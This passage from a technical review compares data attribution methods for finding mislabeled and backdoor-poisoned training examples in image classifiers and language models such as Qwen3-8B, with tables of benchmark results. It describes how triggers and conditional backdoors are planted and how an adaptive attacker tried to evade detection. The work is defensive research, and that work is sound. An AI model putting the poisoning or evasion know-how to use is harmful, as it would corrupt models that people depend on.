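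The method's speed is a better argument for it than its accuracy. At 40% noise, scoring CIFAR-10N took 0.7 seconds with L1, 0.8 with L2 and 2.2 with the isolation forest, compared with 31 seconds for LiSSA self-influence. TRAK ran out of memory on CIFAR-100N. But 31 seconds is short compared with the time it takes to train the network, so the saving matters mainly for larger models or for gradients from more layers.

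Chhabra and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model on four text-classification tasks after flipping 20% of the labels. They kept the 70% of examples that each method ranked best, so here the discarded 30% was large enough to include every error. The isolation forest gave the best test results on three tasks and tied with LiSSA self-influence on the fourth.

Their test with the larger language model Llama-2-13B-chat uses a different task. Given a new prompt, a method has to retrieve the examples of the same category from a set of 900 training examples. The ten categories include reversing the words of a sentence and solving a sum about pizza slices. Outlier gradient analysis gets a perfect score, but it uses ten isolation forests, each trained on the gradients of one category. It is therefore given the categories in advance, which the competing methods have to infer from the prompt. None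 of the examples is mislabeled, so the score does not measure how well a method finds errors.

### Using trusted examples as the query

Someone who has a set of examples with checked labels can use them as the query and look for training examples that make the model worse on them. Zhou, Fan and Jaggi (2025) did this with six language tasks in *HyperINF*. They flipped 20% of the training labels, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large and used the average gradient on a validation set as the query. If the ranking were random, inspecting the top 20% of the examples would find 20% of the errors on average.

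| Method | Errors found in the top 20% | Errors found in the top 40% |
|---|---|---|
| HyperINF | 58% | 72% |
| DataInf | 52% | 61% |
| TracIn | 50% | 58% |
| LiSSA | 36% | 46% |

HyperINF and DataInf are influence functions that approximate the inverse Hessian in different ways. In a simulation with random matrices, HyperINF's approximation converged to the correct answer, while LiSSA's errors often grew with each iteration. TracIn doesn't use the Hessian but still beats LiSSA by a wide margin, which suggests that a bad estimate of the inverse Hessian can be worse than none.

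Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, show that the behaviour measure can matter as much as the method. They gave wrong labels to a random share of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, trained ResNet-18 on them, and kept another 5,000 images with correct labels, 500 per class, as trusted examples. They then ranked the training images by how much each seemed to harm the model's behaviour on the trusted ones, using three measures of that behaviour:

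- **Loss** is the usual training loss on the trusted example's correct label.
- **Target logit** is the raw score that the model gives to the correct class, before it turns its scores into probabilities.
- **Hard margin** is the target logit minus the highest score of any other class.

With 20% of the labels wrong, the AUPRC was as follows:

| Method | Loss | Target logit | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
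| Grad-Dot | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| LiSSA | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

Random ranking scored 0.198. TracIn looks like the worst of the three methods with loss, the usual choice, but it is the best in the table with the target logit. Switching from loss to the target logit makes LiSSA worse. A benchmark that used only one of these measures could therefore rank the methods differently depending on which one it used.

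The measures disagree because they measure different behaviours. If a change to the model adds 1 to the score of every class, the target logit rises by 1, but the probabilities, the loss and the margin stay the same. Li and colleagues checked that approximation alone does not cause the disagreement. With logistic regression on pictures of clothing, they calculated exactly how one training step on each example would change the model's behaviour on the query, and the rankings by loss and by target logit still had a rank correlation of only 0.41.

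Loss also weights the trusted examples unevenly. Its gradient is near zero for those the model already classifies correctly and with confidence, so the ones it gets wrong dominate the query. The target logit doesn't weight examples this way. Loss's uneven weighting may help TracIn, but it doesn't explain why LiSSA does better with the other two measures.

For TracIn, the target logit was the best measure at every noise rate from 5% to 40% and with all four network architectures that Li and colleagues tried. LiSSA's best measure depended on the noise rate, which someone with a real dataset usually doesn't know. Loss was far better than hard margin at 5% noise (0.289 against 0.128), but slightly worse at 20%. LiSSA also fell close to chance with the small network MobileNetV2, where its best AUPRC was 0.237.

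The best choice of method can also depend on how much of the ranking a reviewer plans to check. Grad-Dot with the target logit has one of the lowest scores in the table, yet 99.5% of its top-ranked 1% of images, or about 450, had wrong labels. In the top 10%, its precision fell to 39%, compared with 83% for TracIn with the target logit. TracIn with loss had an AUROC of 0.501, about the same as random ranking, but 81% of its top 1% had wrong labels. It must have ranked other mislabeled images near the bottom, which offset the ones it ranked at the top. Deng and colleagues' AUROC results for ResNet-9 could hide useful rankings in the same way.

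Li and colleagues also removed the top-ranked images and retrained the network. Removing TracIn's top 10% raised test accuracy by 3.20 percentage points with the target logit and by 1.06 with loss. At the precision given above, the 4,500 images removed using the target logit included about 3,700 of the 9,000 errors. LiSSA with hard margin gained 2.21 points. Smaller differences are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues retrained only once for each of three seeds, and removing a random 1% of the images lowered accuracy by 2.58 points while removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.67. For the same reason, it is hard to explain why removing the top 1% lowered accuracy with every method, even those whose top 1% were almost all errors.

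The experiment does not include a ranking of the training images by their own loss or gradient length, which would need no trusted examples, so it doesn't show how much the 5,000 checked labels add. One could also use those labels directly, for instance by training a classifier on them and flagging the training images where its prediction differs from the given label.

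## Finding poisoned examples: tracing a backdoor to its source

When a backdoored model gives an image with the trigger the attacker's label, the poisoned training examples caused that output, so an attribution method should rank them highest when that output is the query. K and Søgaard proposed judging attribution methods by whether they do this. They added a trigger to 100 zeros among their 1,000 MNIST training images and relabeled them as ones. Their queries were 100 test zeros with the same trigger, paired with the label 1, and they again averaged each method's scores over 20 models.

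On MNIST, every averaged method, even the unstable influence function, scored the poisoned images higher as a group than the clean ones. On the handwritten letters, only TracIn and Grad-Cos separated the poisoned images from the rest.

Because the test compares group averages, a method can pass it and still be of little use to a reviewer. Suppose 10 of the 100 poisoned images score 100 and the other 90 score 0, while all 900 clean images score 5. The poisoned average is 10, twice the clean average. But a reviewer working down the ranking would find 10 poisoned images and then have to check all 900 clean ones before reaching another poisoned one.

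### Why poisoned examples can have short gradients

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, explain why many methods overlook poison. They trained a classifier on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 MNIST zeros labeled "airplane". The classifier always calls a handwritten zero an airplane. The 150 training zeros must be responsible, because a classifier trained without them labels handwritten digits almost at random. Yet when the query was a test zero, no existing method consistently ranked the training zeros in its top five across 30 networks, and the influence function ranked frogs first.

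The zeros are easy to learn because they look like each other and unlike everything else in the data. Training on one also helps the model fit the other 149, so their loss soon falls, often to several orders of magnitude below that of the CIFAR-10 images, and their gradients shrink with it. In a two-class logistic regression, for instance, an example's gradient is 5,000 times shorter when the model gives its label a probability of 99.99% than when it gives 50%. Under Grad-Dot, examples with longer gradients can then outrank the zeros, as B outranked A in the first section's table.

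Ranking examples by gradient length can therefore hide poisoned examples, even though it helps to find wrong labels. Grad-Dot self-influence and the L2 version of outlier gradient analysis both rank this way, so they may fail on a backdoor.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to scale every gradient to unit length before comparing it with the query's. Applied to TracIn, this gives a score they call gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

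$$\text{GAS}(z_i,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\,\frac{g_q^{(k)}\cdot g_i^{(k)}}{\lVert g_q^{(k)}\rVert\,\lVert g_i^{(k)}\rVert}.$$

GAS is Grad-Cos computed at each checkpoint and weighted by the learning rate. Dividing by the training example's gradient length removes the penalty for low loss, and dividing by the query's gradient length keeps a few checkpoints from dominating the sum. In the test with the zeros, this scaling improved every method, raising AUPRC by a factor of up to 25, and GAS did best by a wide margin.

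A variant scales each layer's gradient separately. In one backdoored image classifier, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half the length of the query's gradient, so scaling the gradient as a whole could still hide evidence in the other layers.

### Removing the poison from four attacks

Hammoudeh and Lowd then tried GAS on four published attacks. They started from one attacked input and the model's wrong prediction for it, removed the training examples with unusually high scores, and retrained. They repeated this until the prediction changed.

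| Attack | Share of data poisoned | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 1% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Image backdoor | 1.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Text poisoning | 0.07% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Image poisoning with correct labels | 0.2% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The procedure continues until the attack fails on the starting input, so its effect on other inputs with the trigger is better evidence that it works. The speech backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 4.7%, and the image backdoor's from 90.5% to 11.9%. Test accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

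Even a small percentage of the clean data can make up a sizeable share of the examples a reviewer sees. For the image backdoor, 0.50% of the clean data is about 49 images. These were removed along with about 131 poisoned ones, so precision was about 0.73. That is still far better than the unscaled methods, which would have removed so much clean data that Hammoudeh and Lowd left them out of this comparison.

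An attacker who knows about GAS could try to keep the poison's scores low. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this with the image poisoning attack, the hardest of the four for their method. Adding low GAS scores to the attacker's objective reduced the AUPRC for finding the poison only from 0.73 to 0.68. Hammoudeh and Lowd had to use a reduced version of the attack because of memory limits, so a stronger attacker might do better.

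### A backdoor that depends on context

In these experiments, a method could succeed by finding every example that contains the trigger. Li and colleagues designed a harder test, in which the trigger led to a wrong answer only if the prompt also contained a certain kind of context. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions with written explanations. Of these, 500 were poisoned, another 500 contained the trigger in a harmless context and kept the correct answer, and 4,000 were clean. The wording of triggers and contexts varied, so no single phrase identified the poisoned examples.

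The fine-tuned model gave the attacker's answer to 80.9% of prompts with both the trigger and the activating context, while its accuracy on the ordinary and harmless-trigger prompts was about 94%. Li and colleagues used the attacked prompts with the wrong answers as the query. They compared four methods, including LESS, a gradient method for choosing fine-tuning data, and four behaviour measures. Response loss averages the loss over the whole response, and explanation loss covers only the explanation. Answer logit is the raw score of the answer's token, and answer margin is its lead over the best competing choice. The AUPRC was as follows:

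| Method | Response loss | Explanation loss | Answer logit | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.180 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.183 | 0.207 |

Guessing scored 0.105, and ranking by gradient length scored 0.115.

Explanation loss fails because the poison alters only the answers. Response loss includes the answer, but averages it with all the tokens of the explanation. TracIn's lead over Grad-Dot fits Hammoudeh and Lowd's diagnosis, since TracIn includes checkpoints from before the model had fully learned the poison. But gradient length cannot be the whole problem, because LESS compares gradients by their cosine, which ignores their length, and still did poorly.

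With the answer logit, 84% of TracIn's top 500 examples were poisoned, and only 0.1% were harmless examples with the trigger. Li and colleagues removed the top 500 chosen by each method and retrained the model:

| Examples removed | Share of the poison removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All the poison | 100% | 5.0% |
| TracIn, answer logit | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| TracIn, answer margin | 74.7% | 5.1% |
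| TracIn, response loss | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| TRAK, answer logit | 19.5% | 81.1% |
| Random | 10.5% | 80.9% |

Removing three quarters of the poison worked as well as removing all of it and had little effect on accuracy on clean prompts. Removing half worked only sometimes. The 56.3% is an average over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 35 points. This is the threshold effect that makes LDS a poor guide to backdoors. It also means that a search can miss some poisoned examples and still find enough that removing them disables the backdoor.

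The behaviour measures ranked in the same order on two other language models, but TracIn scored high on only one of them. With the answer logit, its AUPRC was 0.855 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.464 on Llama-3.1-8B. The backdoor was weaker on Llama, working on 49% of attacked prompts. On that model, 19% of TracIn's 500 top-ranked examples were harmless ones that contained the trigger, about twice the share expected by chance.

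### Comparing representations instead of gradients

Representation similarity takes less compute. It compares representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally for each input, usually by taking the cosine between the query's representation and each training example's. It does not use the loss, so a low loss does not lower a poisoned example's score.

In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) got very good results with it on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 50 training images in each of the ten classes, giving each class its own trigger and relabeling its poisoned images as the next class. For each of 100 test images with a trigger, they measured how many of the 50 matching poisoned images appeared in a method's top 50.

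| Method | Share of the matching poison in the top 50 |
|---|---|
| Information loss | 100% |
| Representation similarity | 98.5% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 5.8% |
| Grad-Dot | 1.0% |
| TRAK | 0.9% |
| Random | 1.1% |

Information loss, Tailor and colleagues' own method, estimates how much more uncertain the model's output on the query would be without a given set of training examples. It uses gradients of the model's output instead of its loss, so they do not shrink as the model's confidence in a label increases.

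Tailor and colleagues put the other gradient methods at a disadvantage by allowing only the final checkpoint and not averaging TRAK over several models. The influence function may also be more useful than it looks in the table. They averaged the reciprocal rank of the first poisoned image, which is 1 if that image comes first and 0.5 if it comes second. The influence function scored 0.504, compared with 0.045 for guessing. It often put at least one poisoned image near the top, which could be enough for a reviewer to notice a visible trigger.

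Representation similarity was much less reliable in Li and colleagues' test with Qwen3-8B. Its AUPRC averaged 0.492 with a standard deviation of 0.283 over three seeds, and 21% of the 500 examples it ranked highest were harmless ones with the trigger, twice the share expected by chance. Two prompts with the same trigger can have similar representations even if one is paired with a wrong answer and the other with a correct one. Tailor and colleagues' test could not expose this weakness because all its training images with a trigger were poisoned.

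The same limitation applies to the most impressive result for a language model. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces representation gradient tracing (RepT), which describes each example by two vectors from one layer of the model. The first is the representation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the input. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the response, which describes how that representation would have to change to make the response more likely. RepT joins the two vectors and ranks training examples by their cosine similarity to the query.

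One test of RepT used 5,000 instructions, 5% of them poisoned with a trigger and an insulting response. RepT's AUPRC was 1.000 on all three language models tested. The best gradient method reached 0.113, and TracIn stayed between 0.049 and 0.066. But every poisoned prompt began with the same trigger and no clean prompt contained it, so a method that only recognised the trigger would also have got a perfect score.

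A second test in the same paper is harder to pass by spotting a trigger. It mixed 250 harmful requests with compliant answers into 4,750 ordinary instructions, and used other harmful requests as queries. RepT's AUPRC was at least 0.997, compared with 0.591 to 0.728 for LESS and 0.117 to 0.261 for TracIn. Scaling TracIn's gradients raised its AUPRC to between 0.332 and 0.592. In these models, short responses tend to have long gradients, so a dot product gives them higher scores regardless of content. The same scaling hardly helped on the backdoor, where TracIn's AUPRC stayed at or below 0.080.

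The conditional backdoor would be a stricter test of RepT, but Li and colleagues did not include RepT in that comparison. They tried a related idea on another task with Qwen3-8B, in which 500 of 5,000 training examples had wrong answers. Representation similarity alone had an AUPRC of 0.100, no better than guessing. Adding information about what each training example teaches and which behaviour the query measures raised the AUPRC to 0.984, but adding only one of the two was not enough. This supports RepT's use of gradients alongside representations, though it doesn't show that RepT would ignore harmless triggers.

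### What the search starts from

All these searches began with an output that the researchers already knew to be bad. Li and colleagues measured how much this helps by changing the query in their backdoor experiment. For TracIn with the answer logit, the AUPRC was:

| Query | Attacker's wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the trigger | 0.872 | 0.061 |
| Prompt without the trigger | 0.308 | 0.165 |

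The bottom row shows the case where someone suspects a backdoor but has never seen the trigger. Its score of 0.061 is well below the 0.105 from guessing, so the poisoned examples must have been concentrated towards the bottom of the ranking, as one would expect of data that works against the correct answer. Reversing the ranking would have done better than chance.

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) can trace poisoned examples from a single misclassified test image. The method pairs the image with a random label and blurs it, rotates it or changes its colours, then measures how the training images' influence scores change. These changes break the test image's connection to the poison, so the poisoned examples' scores should drop under almost every alteration, while clean examples' scores should show no consistent pattern. The method flags training images whose scores fall by more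 than a set amount nearly every time.

They compared it with the influence function it builds on, EK-FAC, using three attacks on each of two datasets with 50,000 training images:

| Dataset and attack | Δ-Influence precision | Δ-Influence recall | EK-FAC precision | EK-FAC recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small patch | 17.6% | 99.1% | 2.8% | 67.1% |
| CIFAR-10, faint pattern | 13.3% | 100% | 2.9% | 100% |
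| CIFAR-10, correct labels | 3.3% | 19.4% | 0.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-100, small patch | 37.3% | 96.9% | 3.2% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-100, faint pattern | 2.9% | 100% | 0.9% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-100, correct labels | 2.1% | 62.4% | 0.4% | 47.2% |

After retraining without the flagged images, attack success was below 5% in all six cases with Δ-Influence and in three with EK-FAC. But most of the flagged images were clean. For the faint pattern on CIFAR-100, Δ-Influence flagged about 4,300 images, of which 125 were poisoned. Removing a few thousand clean images may reduce accuracy only slightly, but inspecting them would be a lot of work for a reviewer.

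In the attack with correct labels on CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 97 of the 500 poisoned images, and its AUROC was 0.38, worse than guessing. Yet removing the images it flagged stopped the attack completely, while removing the other 403 poisoned images left the attack fully effective. *Δ-Influence* concludes that only a few of the poisoned images made the attack work. However, the flagged set also contained about 2,800 clean images, whose removal may have helped.

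A poisoned training image was a less reliable starting point than a misclassified test image. With a poisoned training image as the query for this attack, Δ-Influence found 8.4% of the poisoned examples on CIFAR-10, and the attack still worked every time. On CIFAR-100 it found 84.0%, and the attack stopped working. Using several misclassified test images helped more. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, using five misclassified images instead of one raised precision against the small patch from 49.0% to 66.7%, but using ten added only half a percentage point more.

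Hammoudeh and Lowd also looked for a way to begin without a known bad output. Their reasoning is that most predictions depend a little on many training examples, while an attacked prediction depends heavily on a small group. The search works as follows:

1. Take a set of inputs that might include attacked ones, and use each with the model's own prediction as a query.
2. Compute the GAS scores of all training examples for each query.
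3. Subtract the median score and divide by a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot distort.
4. Rank the inputs by their κ-th largest result, where κ is a small number chosen in advance. A high value means that at least κ training examples have unusual influence on that prediction.

This method found the attacked inputs almost perfectly for the two backdoors and the text poisoning. For the image poisoning attack, where only one input was a target, AUPRC was above 0.8, so the target was usually ranked first. Ranking all the inputs with a single checkpoint, then recalculating with every checkpoint only for the most suspicious tenth, saves time on large models.

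The search can miss attacks that use fewer than κ examples. It can also miss attacks whose examples make up around 10% of the data, as in K and Søgaard's MNIST test and Li and colleagues' conditional backdoor, because such a large group doesn't stand out. The search works only if the set of inputs being checked includes one with the trigger. Otherwise, the backdoor stays inactive and there is no unusual prediction to trace.
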